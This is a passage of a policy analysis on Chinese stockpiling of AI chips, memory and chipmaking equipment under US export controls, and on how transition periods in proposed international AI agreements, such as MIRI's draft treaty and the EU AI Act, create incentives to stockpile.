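If Huawei had started on its share in January 2025, it would have run out around the end of May 2026. In fact it had already used some in late 2024. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 Huawei had made about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs from this stock. With losses, they took five and ten stacks each:

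(300,000 × 5) + (610,000 × 10) = 7.6 million stacks

This left 2.8 million stacks, enough for another 280,000 910Cs, or less than five months of production at the 2025 rate. Epoch AI thinks memory smuggled in during 2025 may have spared enough of the stock to make 150,000 more chips, which would extend the supply to about seven months. It calls its estimate of smuggling highly speculative.

How long the stock lasted depended on how fast it was used as well as on its size. Patel and colleagues calculate that Chinese factories could have made enough processor dies for more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if memory had not been a constraint. At that rate, Huawei's share of the stock would have lasted ten weeks. Huawei could make it last longer only by producing fewer accelerators than its factories allowed, so the shortage limited production well before the stock ran out. This probably explains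 why Patel and colleagues, writing in September 2025, expected memory to limit production by the end of that year, while Epoch AI estimates that the stock would run out in 2026.

Some HBM still reached China after the deadline. The rule covers memory sold on its own, while memory packaged with a processor falls under the limits on processors instead. Patel and colleagues reported that two companies had supplied Chinese buyers with packages in which the processor did not work. Presumably the buyers wanted only the memory. The trade seems to have stopped after SemiAnalysis exposed it, although other routes may have stayed open.

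### Huawei's processor dies

Huawei also had more than 2.9 million processor dies made by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Each 910C uses two dies, so Huawei had enough for at most 1.45 million 910Cs, which made the two stocks fairly well matched. Patel and colleagues expected the dies to run out by about June 2026 and thought Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower without them.

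But Huawei could also get processors from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, which by late 2025 could process an estimated 45,000 wafers a month on its most advanced lines. (A wafer is a disc of silicon on which a factory makes many dies at once.) Patel and colleagues calculate that a few per cent of that capacity would be enough for more than a million Ascend dies, though SMIC still had to discard many of the large ones because they were faulty. Epoch AI reports that the dies in Huawei's 2026 accelerators are about 40 per cent smaller than those in the 910C, probably because a small die is less likely to contain a defect.

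The stock of dies lasted until a Chinese factory could take over, but the stock of memory did not last that long. The Chinese government's requests in trade talks with the United States reflected this difference. According to Patel and colleagues, it asked for looser controls on HBM but not for more access to TSMC or for the advanced machines that print circuits onto silicon.

### Buying chipmaking machines

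Chipmaking machines are the closest match to CFC plants, because they can keep producing for years after their sale becomes illegal.

Equipment buyers also had longer to act, because the main sellers are in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, and each government sets its own dates. The United States usually exempts Japanese and Dutch companies from its equipment rules on the grounds that their own governments will adopt similar ones. Patel and colleagues report that in many cases those governments follow six months later or not at all. In the meantime, Chinese companies rush to order years' worth of equipment. Japanese suppliers can charge more for fast delivery, while their American competitors can sell nothing. Many important suppliers were getting well over 40 per cent of their revenue from China.

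Because their deadline came later, Japanese companies took sales from American ones, much as CFC production had moved from Europe and America to India and China, which also had later deadlines.

The December 2024 rule closed only part of this gap. It extended American controls to foreign machines that contain even one chip made with American equipment, which could in principle cover every chipmaking machine in the world. But it exempted exports from countries with equivalent controls. CSIS notes that a separate list exempted 33 countries, including Japan and most of the European Union, from some licence requirements. South Korea was not on the list.

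The rule also did not restrict older equipment. Government officials told CSIS that the limit for one class of printing machine began at the NXT:2000i, made by the Dutch company ASML. Patel and colleagues say that ASML's earlier NXT:1980 can make the kind of processor used in the Ascend, though more slowly and at greater cost.

SemiAnalysis estimated in autumn 2024 that Huawei would spend $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment that year, 27 per cent more than in 2023. Huawei had bought almost none in 2022 and was now the world's fourth-largest customer. These figures are rough. They imply about $13 billion for 2023 and 2024 together, while Patel and colleagues elsewhere put Huawei's total purchases at "over $9B".

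In 2024, the Chinese memory maker CXMT bought enough machines for several years because it expected the United States to put it on the Entity List, which would have cut it off from most American equipment. The United States left CXMT off the list in December and still had not added it by September 2025, so the company could keep buying machines. However, the December rule restricted sales of some HBM-making equipment to any buyer in China, including machines that etch the deep, narrow holes through which stacked dies connect to one another.

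Spending alone does not show whether a company is storing machines or expanding. CXMT had good reasons to expand, and by the second quarter of 2026 it had 10 per cent of world revenue from DRAM, the ordinary memory used in computers. The capacity it needed for those sales also takes it part of the way to making HBM, which consists of stacked DRAM dies. CFC plants raise the same problem, because a plant built to supply refrigerator makers also happened to raise the national baseline.

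Some chipmaking machines need a software key from the manufacturer to keep running. The Bureau of Industry and Security stated in the December rule that a key falls under the same controls as the machine or program it unlocks. If the United States restricts a company after it has bought a machine, the seller may therefore need a licence to renew the key. Donors had no similar control over CFC plants and could only pay the owners to close them.

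Chinese companies may now be stockpiling equipment in case of export controls that nobody has announced. The Dutch company Besi makes machines that join dies directly, copper to copper, and these are still legal to export to China. According to Epoch AI, China's share of Besi's sales rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the last quarter. But Huawei needs such machines for its plans to stack processor dies, so the rise could reflect ordinary demand rather than stockpiling.

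### Chinese HBM in 2026

Forecasts of how much HBM Chinese companies would make in 2026 varied widely. Patel and colleagues expected about 2 million stacks from CXMT, enough for at least 250,000 910Cs. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* gives a guess of about 7 million for CXMT and other Chinese manufacturers. It calls them "dies", but its arithmetic works only if it means finished stacks. That would be enough for about 600,000 accelerators, with eight stacks in each and 30 per cent lost in manufacturing.

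The lower forecast looks closer to correct. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* reported in January 2026 that technical problems and pressure to use Chinese suppliers were delaying CXMT's mass production of HBM3, a generation newer than the HBM2E in Huawei's stock. A smaller company, JHICC, was making HBM2E, mostly for testing and niche uses. By spring, Tsai's *CXMT HBM3 timeline slips, mass production unlikely in 2026* was citing Korean reports of further delay.

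CXMT did make progress on the next generation, HBM3E. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported in August that the company had begun making it in small quantities. In late October, Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reported more cautiously that CXMT had sent samples to several AI chip designers and expected to begin limited production within two months.

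Only 20 to 30 per cent of CXMT's HBM3E chips worked, compared with about 70 per cent at SK Hynix. One of Reuters' sources said that in tests the Chinese memory performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. It will probably cost more than the foreign product. A company with other suppliers would be unlikely to start production on these terms, so the decision to do so is a sign of how short supply had become.

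Digital Today reports that CXMT plans to switch 60,000 wafers a month, a fifth of its capacity, to HBM. Epoch AI uses a SemiAnalysis estimate of 30,000 a month by the end of 2026, up from 5,000 a year earlier. Epoch AI also assumes that it takes five months from starting a wafer to finishing an accelerator, so most of the output from capacity added in the second half of 2026 will not reach customers until 2027.

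Epoch AI estimates that CXMT and another Chinese manufacturer, XMC, will provide Huawei with enough HBM for about 240,000 accelerators in 2026, at 96 gigabytes each, or 23 million gigabytes in total. The accelerators Huawei made in 2025 contained about 93 million gigabytes, based on output figures from Patel and colleagues, so Chinese HBM would replace roughly a quarter of what Huawei was using. Downing (2026) wrote in late November, in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, that no Chinese memory maker was yet producing HBM in volume. Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without saying who made it.

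Huawei has also designed around the shortage. One version of its 2026 accelerator, which may account for half of its output this year, appears to use a slower kind of memory that CXMT already makes in quantity. This memory holds as much data as the 910C's but delivers it at half the speed. Huawei sells this version for the stage of running an AI model that depends less on memory speed, and saves its HBM for the other stage.

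Prices suggest that memory was scarce by the autumn. Reuters reported in September that Huawei and three other Chinese designers had raised the prices of their AI chips by 20 to 50 per cent, and in October that HBM from unofficial sources could cost several times the normal price. Memory was short everywhere, so export controls were not the only cause. Even Nvidia, which gets more HBM than anyone else, was reducing the amount planned for its best accelerator for the following year, according to Epoch AI.

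The control's effect on China's production of AI chips is harder to estimate. Patel and colleagues put Huawei's 2026 output at about 300,000 910Cs under the control and more than 5 million without it. For the second number, they assumed that Huawei could get memory for every processor die in their forecast, so that number depends on how quickly Chinese factories increase die output. They were also arguing for stricter enforcement, and they did not account for an accelerator that needs no HBM.

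The stockpiled equipment will continue to affect supply long after Huawei has used up its Samsung memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei gets from Chinese manufacturers, but only 11 times as much in 2028, as CXMT and XMC increase their output and waste less of it.

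## 2025 and 2026: chip stocks while the rules kept changing

In 2025 and 2026 the United States repeatedly changed which AI chips China could buy, and the Chinese government began to refuse some of the chips it allowed. By early November 2026 about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 accelerators were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report. Beijing withheld approval even though Chinese companies were short of computing power.

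### A worldwide rule that nobody enforced

On 13 January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, the Commerce Department announced the "AI Diffusion Rule", which limited chip sales to most of the world. Close allies could buy freely, and China remained barred. Most other countries could each import the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100s over three years, with exceptions for small orders and approved data-centre companies. Companies had until 15 May, 120 days after publication, to comply.

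The delay gave buyers in the capped countries a reason to import early, but it also gave opponents four months to get rid of the rule. Chip companies and American allies protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster. The announcement came two days before the compliance date. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not formally remove most of the rule until November 2026.

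Anyone who had bought early only to beat the May deadline had therefore paid for chips sooner than necessary. Buyers face this risk whenever a government announces a limit it may not keep, as coal and oil traders did with the American climate bills of 2009 and 2010.

### The $16 billion of H20 orders

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the October 2023 rule stopped sales of the A800 and H800. The chip does about 15 per cent as many 16-bit calculations a second as the H100, but it has more memory, which makes it good at running trained AI models.

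The Information reported in April 2025 that Chinese companies had ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of the year. That was nearly as much as Nvidia's $17.1 billion revenue from China in the whole year to January 2025. Buyers had reason to hurry, because news outlets had reported in January that American officials were considering a ban. But the Chinese company DeepSeek had also released a popular AI model that month, and many companies wanted chips to run it.

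On 9 April the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, with no grace period. According to its accounts, Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement, could not ship another $2.5 billion, and expected to lose $8 billion of sales in the following quarter. The total of $15.1 billion is close to the value of the orders The Information reported, so most of those orders were probably real. Buyers received less than a third of what they ordered. At $12,000 to $15,000 each, a price range Reuters had reported, $4.6 billion bought 300,000 to 380,000 chips.

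Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion for H20 chips it could not sell and materials it had promised to buy. The sudden rule had left a large stockpile with Nvidia rather than with its customers.

### Chips and magnets

In April 2025, China responded to American tariffs by requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets made with them, which are used in electric motors. Within two months, some foreign carmakers had to pause production. The two governments reached an outline agreement in London in June, and in July Nvidia said that the American government had promised to license the H20 again. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said this was part of the deal on magnets.

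China would have had an advantage in this exchange even without stockpiling, because it could wait longer for chips than carmakers could wait for magnets. A car factory uses up magnets every day, so production stops soon after deliveries do. A data centre keeps using the same accelerators, so if imports stop, it can't expand but keeps the computing power it has.

In August Donald Trump announced that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from the chips they could again sell to China. By then Chinese officials were discouraging purchases. China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, which the company denied. According to the Financial Times, Lutnick had also offended officials by saying that the United States wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology.

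The US government did grant some licences, as TrendForce reported, but the large orders never came. According to a summary of Nvidia's November 2025 earnings call by the software company VectorShift, H20 sales that quarter were only about $50 million, roughly 1 per cent of the figure for early 2025, because of geopolitical problems and growing competition in China.

The two countries had a similar exchange that autumn. The United States extended its Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms, and China announced much wider controls on rare earths. On 30 October Trump and Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, agreed to suspend both measures for a year.

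In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, which does more than six times as many 16-bit calculations a second as the H20. This decision is less clearly connected with minerals. Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), also a Reuters report, says it followed both the summit and months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Lutnick had said that H20 sales were allowed in exchange for rare earths, but neither government seems to have publicly said the same of the H200.

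### The H200 in 2026

The January 2026 licensing rule turned Trump's announcement into policy, and a 25 per cent tariff replaced the revenue share. The United States collects the tariff when H200 chips, made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, enter the country on their way to China. The chips probably take this route because the American constitution forbids taxes on exports.

By May, the US government had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Each company could reportedly buy up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

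Few of Nvidia's H200 chips reached China at first. In mid-July, the American commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached the mainland and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Around the same time, The Information reported that Chinese officials would let companies buy limited numbers for training AI models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all. The officials wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for inference, which means running finished models.

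By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Nvidia still assumed no revenue from data-centre processors in China in the next-quarter forecast it published later that month. In the quarter to 25 October it sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China, about 2 per cent of its $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue. In 2023 China and the other restricted destinations had accounted for 20 to 25 per cent.

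On 17 November Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, said without giving a reason that Nvidia was no longer shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume.

Two days later the new rule on remote access took effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million points of total processing performance, the measure the United States has used since 2023. An H200 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold.

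This rule applies to some chips that companies bought before it existed. Morrison Foerster explain that it also applies if a data centre changes what it uses its chips for after importing them. For example, a foreign data centre that bought H200s for local customers may need a licence before it rents them to a Chinese company. The 90-day grace period for data centres that already served Chinese companies ends on 17 February 2027. Earlier controls had not stopped Chinese companies from using the accelerators they already had, but their access to chips in someone else's data centre is much less secure.

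### Orders, shipments and chips in use

News reports about Chinese chip purchases often give only one of three figures: the number of chips ordered, shipped or delivered. These figures can differ greatly.

| | Ordered or permitted | Sold or likely to be supplied | Known to have reached buyers in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20, early 2025 | At least $16 billion ordered | $4.6 billion sold | No separate figure |
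| H20, August to October 2025 | Some US licences | About $50 million sold | No separate figure |
| H200, 2026 | Up to 100,000 for each approved company | $2.4 billion sold, August to October | About 10,000 each for several companies |
| RTX PRO 5500, autumn 2026 | More than 6 million cards ordered | Perhaps 5 to 10 per cent of orders | No figure yet |

The RTX PRO 5500, a graphics card for powerful desktop computers, is much weaker than Nvidia's best data-centre chips but is legal to sell to China. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million at about $11,400 each, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026), another Reuters report. Orders from all of China totalled more than 6 million, while Nvidia indicated that it could make no more than 3 million worldwide in 2027.

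Some of these orders are probably inflated. A company that expects to receive a tenth of what it orders has a reason to order ten times what it needs. At 5 to 10 per cent, China would get 300,000 to 600,000 cards, worth $3.4 billion to $6.8 billion.

It is harder to tell whether the chips in Hong Kong are a Chinese stockpile. Six hundred thousand H200s would cost about $15 billion at an assumed price of $25,000 each, more than six times what Nvidia sold to China in the quarter before the Reuters report. Perhaps Nvidia or its distributors still owned most of them, or Reuters' two sources gave too high a number. Ownership matters because Nvidia could sell chips it still owns to other customers, while chips that Chinese companies have paid for are a Chinese stockpile. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so these chips have already crossed the border where the controls apply.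 Beijing could let them into the mainland whenever it chose, subject to the conditions of the American licences.

None of these figures shows how many accelerators are running. A delivered chip may sit unused for months for lack of a building, electricity or the other parts of a server.

### How quickly a stock loses value

A stock of accelerators loses value mainly because newer ones do more for the same money. Epoch AI has estimated that performance per dollar improves by about 30 per cent a year. At that rate, a buyer could replace the computing power of a $1 million stock for about $770,000 after one year, $590,000 after two and $455,000 after three. The H200 is already two generations behind Vera Rubin, which Nvidia said in November 2026 it had shipped.

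A stock of chips also matters less as other countries buy more. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose by 110 per cent in the year to October 2026. Suppose one country owns 100 accelerators and can't buy more, while a rival buys 100 in the first year and doubles its purchases every year. After three years the rival has 700, even if chips haven't improved.

But resale prices in China have risen. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s was on offer in the mainland for more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) notes that this was an asking price, and reports that a university tender that month priced two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each. A year earlier, the server price was about 250,000 yuan per chip, including the rest of the machine. So the tender also suggests a large increase, though a smaller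 one than the asking price does.

Chinese buyers cannot easily get newer chips. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan in China, over three times as much as an H200 server. If the Blackwell servers also hold eight chips, they do only about 2.3 times as many 16-bit calculations, so a Chinese buyer would pay almost 50% more per calculation. Smuggling meets some of the demand, and Huang accepted in congressional testimony that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China, according to *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026).

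A stock of accelerators therefore matters less to the country as a whole each year, but its owner may still profit from it. This makes hoarding more attractive than it would be in an open market, at least until Chinese manufacturers can offer something as good for less.

### Nvidia's software and Huawei's output

Lock-in occurs when past investment makes it hard to change course. With AI chips, much of that investment is in software. Developers have used Nvidia's CUDA tools to write programs for its chips for almost twenty years. To move to Huawei's Ascend chips, they have to convert and test those programs and learn to debug a less familiar system.

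Switching away from Nvidia's chips is harder for training than for inference. Inference, or running a finished model, involves a fairly small set of operations, which engineers can adapt once and then use for millions of customers. Training a new model requires constant experiments, and a fault can ruin weeks of work on thousands of chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had failed to train a new model on Huawei chips and went back to Nvidia's for training, while still trying to use Huawei's for inference. In 2026 Chinese officials made the same distinction when they offered to let companies import H200s for training.

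Epoch AI's memory figures imply that Huawei could make about 520,000 accelerators with HBM in 2026. If these are half of its output and the rest use slower Chinese memory, its total would be about 1 million, compared with about 805,000 in 2025. The increase in computing power is uncertain because the new chips have smaller processor dies.

The stock of chips waiting in Hong Kong is large compared with Huawei's output. SemiAnalysis puts Huawei's 910C at about 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second, against 989 trillion for the H200. By these figures, 600,000 H200s have about as much raw computing power as all the Ascends that Huawei made in 2025.

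Huang has said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for data-centre AI chips fell from a near monopoly to effectively nothing, and James describes Chinese-made chips as cornering the market. But sales of Chinese-made chips are weak evidence that developers have stopped depending on CUDA, because neither the US nor the Chinese government lets them choose freely. The orders for 6 million graphics cards, even if inflated, suggest that companies would still buy a weaker Nvidia product in large numbers. Huawei and other Chinese designers have also been able to raise their prices, so Chinese companies seem to be buying whatever chips they can get.

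Companies that bought A800s and H20s before the deadlines prolonged their dependence on Nvidia, because the chips still run CUDA programs and keep engineers in practice with them. Huawei's stock of foreign memory and processor dies helped it become a competitor to Nvidia. The dies went into its Ascend chips, which gave customers a reason to learn Huawei's software.

### Did stocks let China refuse?

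In Beccherle and Tirole's model, a stockpile should strengthen a country's bargaining position because it leaves the country better off if talks fail. If Chinese companies had enough chips for another year, Beijing could turn down the H20 or the H200 without losing much and ask for something better.

This explanation fits the summer of 2025 fairly well. Chinese companies had received several hundred thousand H20s only months before, and Huawei still had a large supply of foreign memory and dies. The H20 was also weak for training, so refusing it was a smaller loss.

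It fits late 2026 badly. Huawei was running low on foreign memory and the price of H200 servers had tripled, yet Beijing still withheld approval for large imports. A government with a comfortable stock would not normally allow such a shortage.

Beijing more likely accepted the shortage to guarantee customers for Chinese chipmakers. The refusal mostly hurts the companies that need computing power, while the government gets a domestic industry that is less exposed to the next American rule. Both Reuters reports attribute the import limits to worries about dependence on American technology. Those worries are reasonable after four years in which Washington repeatedly changed what it allowed, and Nvidia's halt in November gave Beijing another reason to worry.

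Rented computing abroad may also have made it easier for Beijing to refuse the chips. If most of the approved H200s had to stay outside the mainland, Chinese companies could use Nvidia chips in other countries while Beijing protected its home market. The November rule may remove that option. If Beijing approves large imports soon after existing data centres reach their February deadline, that would suggest it had been relying on foreign data centres more than on stocks.

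### Delayed effects or faster self-sufficiency

Stocks make it easy to judge export controls too early. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, led many people to conclude that the controls had failed. The company said it had trained the model on 2,048 H800s, a chip that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. The model showed what good engineers could do with chips from before the ban, but it was little evidence of what they could do once those chips wore out or fell too far behind. Huawei's production in 2025 is also misleading, because it depended on stocks of foreign memory and dies.

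The other reading is that controls have helped China become self-sufficient sooner. Huang argues that they could give Huawei a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). A Chinese company that can't buy Nvidia's chips has to help Huawei improve its chips, and its spending funds Huawei's next generation. In the same article, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagrees and says the United States should sell China neither powerful chips nor the machines to make them.

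Both men have commercial interests here, since Nvidia wants to sell in China and Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of boosting Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

The events of 2025 and 2026 fit poorly with Huang's argument that access to American chips keeps China dependent on them. If he were right, Chinese purchases should have recovered when Washington relaxed its rules, but Beijing limited imports and told companies to favour Chinese processors. His supporters could reply that Beijing lost trust in American supplies once Washington had cut them off, and that no later offer could restore it. However, China's subsidies for chipmakers are much older than the controls on accelerators,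 so some of the shift to Chinese processors would have happened anyway.

Both readings can be true at different times. Controls can leave China with much less computing power for several years and still bring forward the date when it can make its own chips. Whether the United States gains depends on how long the shortage lasts and what the United States does in that time. Chinese output in 2027 will be better evidence than output in 2025 was, because Huawei will have little foreign memory left to use.

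## Transition periods in proposed AI agreements

No international agreement limits how many AI accelerators a country may own or how large a model it may train. Researchers have drafted several such agreements, but most give more detail on how to monitor chips than on what people may do before monitoring starts. The most complete draft gives countries 120 days after it takes effect to register their chips and sets no cut-off date for compensation.

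### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, wants governments to stop the development of AI that far surpasses people. Its researchers published a full treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The United States and China would run the agreement together, and each could veto its technical decisions.

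The draft limits the number of calculations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs above 10^22 FLOP would need approval from inspectors. To prevent secret training, members would have to keep any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take two years to reach the banned level.

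Members would have 120 days after the treaty takes effect to find these clusters, register them and move them into declared facilities. Owners would keep their chips and could continue running existing models under monitoring. The draft does not cap a country's total holdings, so a country would not gain an explicit allowance by having more chips on day 120.

A country that stockpiles chips before joining might implicitly gain a larger share of later production. The draft agreement allows the United States and China to limit yearly chip production to what members need to replace old chips and expand modestly. If they divided production by replacement needs, and chips lasted five years, a country that joined with 4 million chips would get 800,000 a year and a country that joined with 1 million would get 200,000.

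An appendix gives a different timetable, in which monitoring starts on the first day for clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents, by day 10 for those above 1,000 and by day 100 for those above 100. The smallest clusters get two years, which conflicts with the 120 days in the main text. Large clusters come first because they are the most dangerous and the easiest to find. Scher and colleagues accept that a staged approach may give states more opportunities to hide chips.

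Governments could compensate owners by buying their chips, or offer cheap electricity to those who move them into monitored buildings. They could also buy broken chips at a lower price, so that nobody repairs them in secret. A company that bought chips a month before the treaty would qualify on the same terms as one that bought them years earlier. This is probably less of a problem than it was for CFC plants, because owners can still earn money by using their chips for permitted work, and so lose less.

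The treaty's treatment of finished models creates a bigger incentive to rush. Members could keep using any model trained before the treaty, however large, because many are already public and nobody can recall them. Members could use no more than 10^23 FLOP to train these models further. A company that expects the treaty therefore has a reason to train the largest model it can beforehand. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 100,000 H100s take less than three hours to reach the banned level of computation. In the last 120 days before the treaty, the same cluster could train a model with about a thousand times that much.

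The draft is stricter about chipmaking machines than about chips. Members could normally sell each other chips, but a sale of machines would need the agreement of both the United States and China. Chips last only a few years, but a country could join, import machines to build its own chip industry, and then leave. A country that left would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment.

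### Counting chips that already exist

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements. Four set limits on training, from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, and the other four focus on verification and do not specify a limit. One of the stricter proposals, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), sets the limit at 10^25 FLOP and would also cap chip production and create a global register of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten's list of policies omits compensation, although the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft includes it.

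Under the proposed scheme, most existing chips come under control when a country declares them on joining. If inspectors track every new chip from the factory, they then need to find only the chips that members left out of their initial declarations. The best time to hide chips would therefore be before joining.

Sales records can limit how many chips go missing. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China and the remainder to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace much of this remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

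Finding the buildings is harder. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is recognisable in satellite images. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of coolers as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. A state that actively conceals its sites might hide even one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Enforcing a threshold of 16 H100s therefore depends heavily on paperwork and informants.

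*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also treats existing chips as a problem but suggests that inspectors could retroactively establish where many of them are and who owns them. Any agreement that used past holdings as its baseline would need this information.

### Pauses announced years ahead

Some proposals would leave much more time before a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) summarises Plan A, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race towards superintelligence, pause the most advanced development in 2035 and resume it in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its computing power and inspectors count the chips. Unless the agreement also limited chip purchases between 2029 and 2035, both countries would have six years to build up their stocks before the inspections.

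Gan models what happens if stocks keep growing during the pause itself. In the example, one country is six months behind the other and computing power doubles every six months. If the trailing country secretly resumes development at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up. If it waits until two years into the pause, it has so much more computing power that it needs less than six. The leader then has less time to respond, so it must spend more on monitoring to deter cheating. After about 19 months, adequate monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to at least one side.

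Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, still well short of Plan A's five years. The figures depend on assumptions about growth and what each country values, so they are not forecasts, but the mechanism is a good reason not to rely on a single count at signing.

Chip stocks could also matter when a pause ends. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reports a warning from the AI Futures Project that computing power left unused under an agreement could allow extremely fast development afterwards. In the paper's own model, however, early pauses can reduce risk even while chips accumulate. In its example, a pause raises risk if it begins after about month 13.

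Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that a known expiry date lets developers prepare for it. They can build up capacity before a limit ends, whereas a grace period lets them do so before it begins. Finke also recommends four months' notice before a country withdraws, because the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about that long. If an outsider began building one, members would have time to leave and stay ahead.

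The same construction time is a rough guide to how long the notice period for a new limit can safely be. With less than four months' notice, almost nobody could plan and finish a large data centre before the limit took effect, though people could still buy and store chips.

### What the proposals take from the Montreal Protocol

Supporters of AI agreements often cite the Montreal Protocol as proof that countries can give up a dangerous technology together. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal for a single international AI developer, cites the replacement of CFCs with HFCs. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a treaty proposal, also cites the protocol as a precedent. Both use it to show that such cooperation is possible, which is different from proposing that an AI agreement include a ten-year delay or a fund like the protocol's.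 *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) takes its principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties instead.

The Montreal Protocol's trade ban has closer parallels in the AI proposals. Under the Secure Chips Agreement proposed in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), members would withhold the most advanced chips from countries that stayed out. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement has a similar rule. Like the CFC trade ban, it would put the most pressure on countries that cannot make the product themselves.

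Two proposals include money for poorer countries. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) suggests shared access to computing power and a voluntary trust fund or credit scheme. Like the Multilateral Fund, this would benefit poorer countries, but it would pay for more access to AI, while the Multilateral Fund pays for phasing out ozone-depleting substances.

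The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) proposes that governments auction permits for computing power. They could spend the revenue on auditors and testing facilities in countries that lack them. The auction would not need a baseline, because a country's permits would depend on what it paid rather than on how many chips it already had. Rich countries could still buy most of the permits.

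### Older models under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which is already in force, gives older models a later deadline. Since 2 August 2025, providers of new general-purpose models (models that can do many different tasks) have had to meet requirements such as being transparent about how the models were made. Providers of models that were on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, the general-purpose category covers models that can generate language and took more than 10^23 FLOP to train.

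The EU changed much of the AI Act's timetable in 2026 but kept the August 2027 deadline for older models, as the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows. As of December 2026, providers of those models have eight months left to comply. The provision on fines for model providers has applied since 2 August 2026.

A company could gain two more years to comply by releasing a model in July 2025 instead of August. The extra time was probably worth little, because companies replace their models often. The law also sets no quota that an early release could increase.

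Transition rules for existing models are harder to apply when a model is updated. Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* explains that if a company released both a model and its modified version before the cut-off, both have until 2027 to comply, and if it released both afterwards, both must comply at once. Neither case covers an old model modified after the cut-off. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft addresses this with a separate limit on further training of old models.

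The Act is more lenient toward AI systems in "high-risk" uses. Systems already on the market when the rules for their category begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, though those for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This open-ended exemption gives companies a stronger reason to release products early and a reason to limit later improvements.

### A cap of 1 million or 3 million

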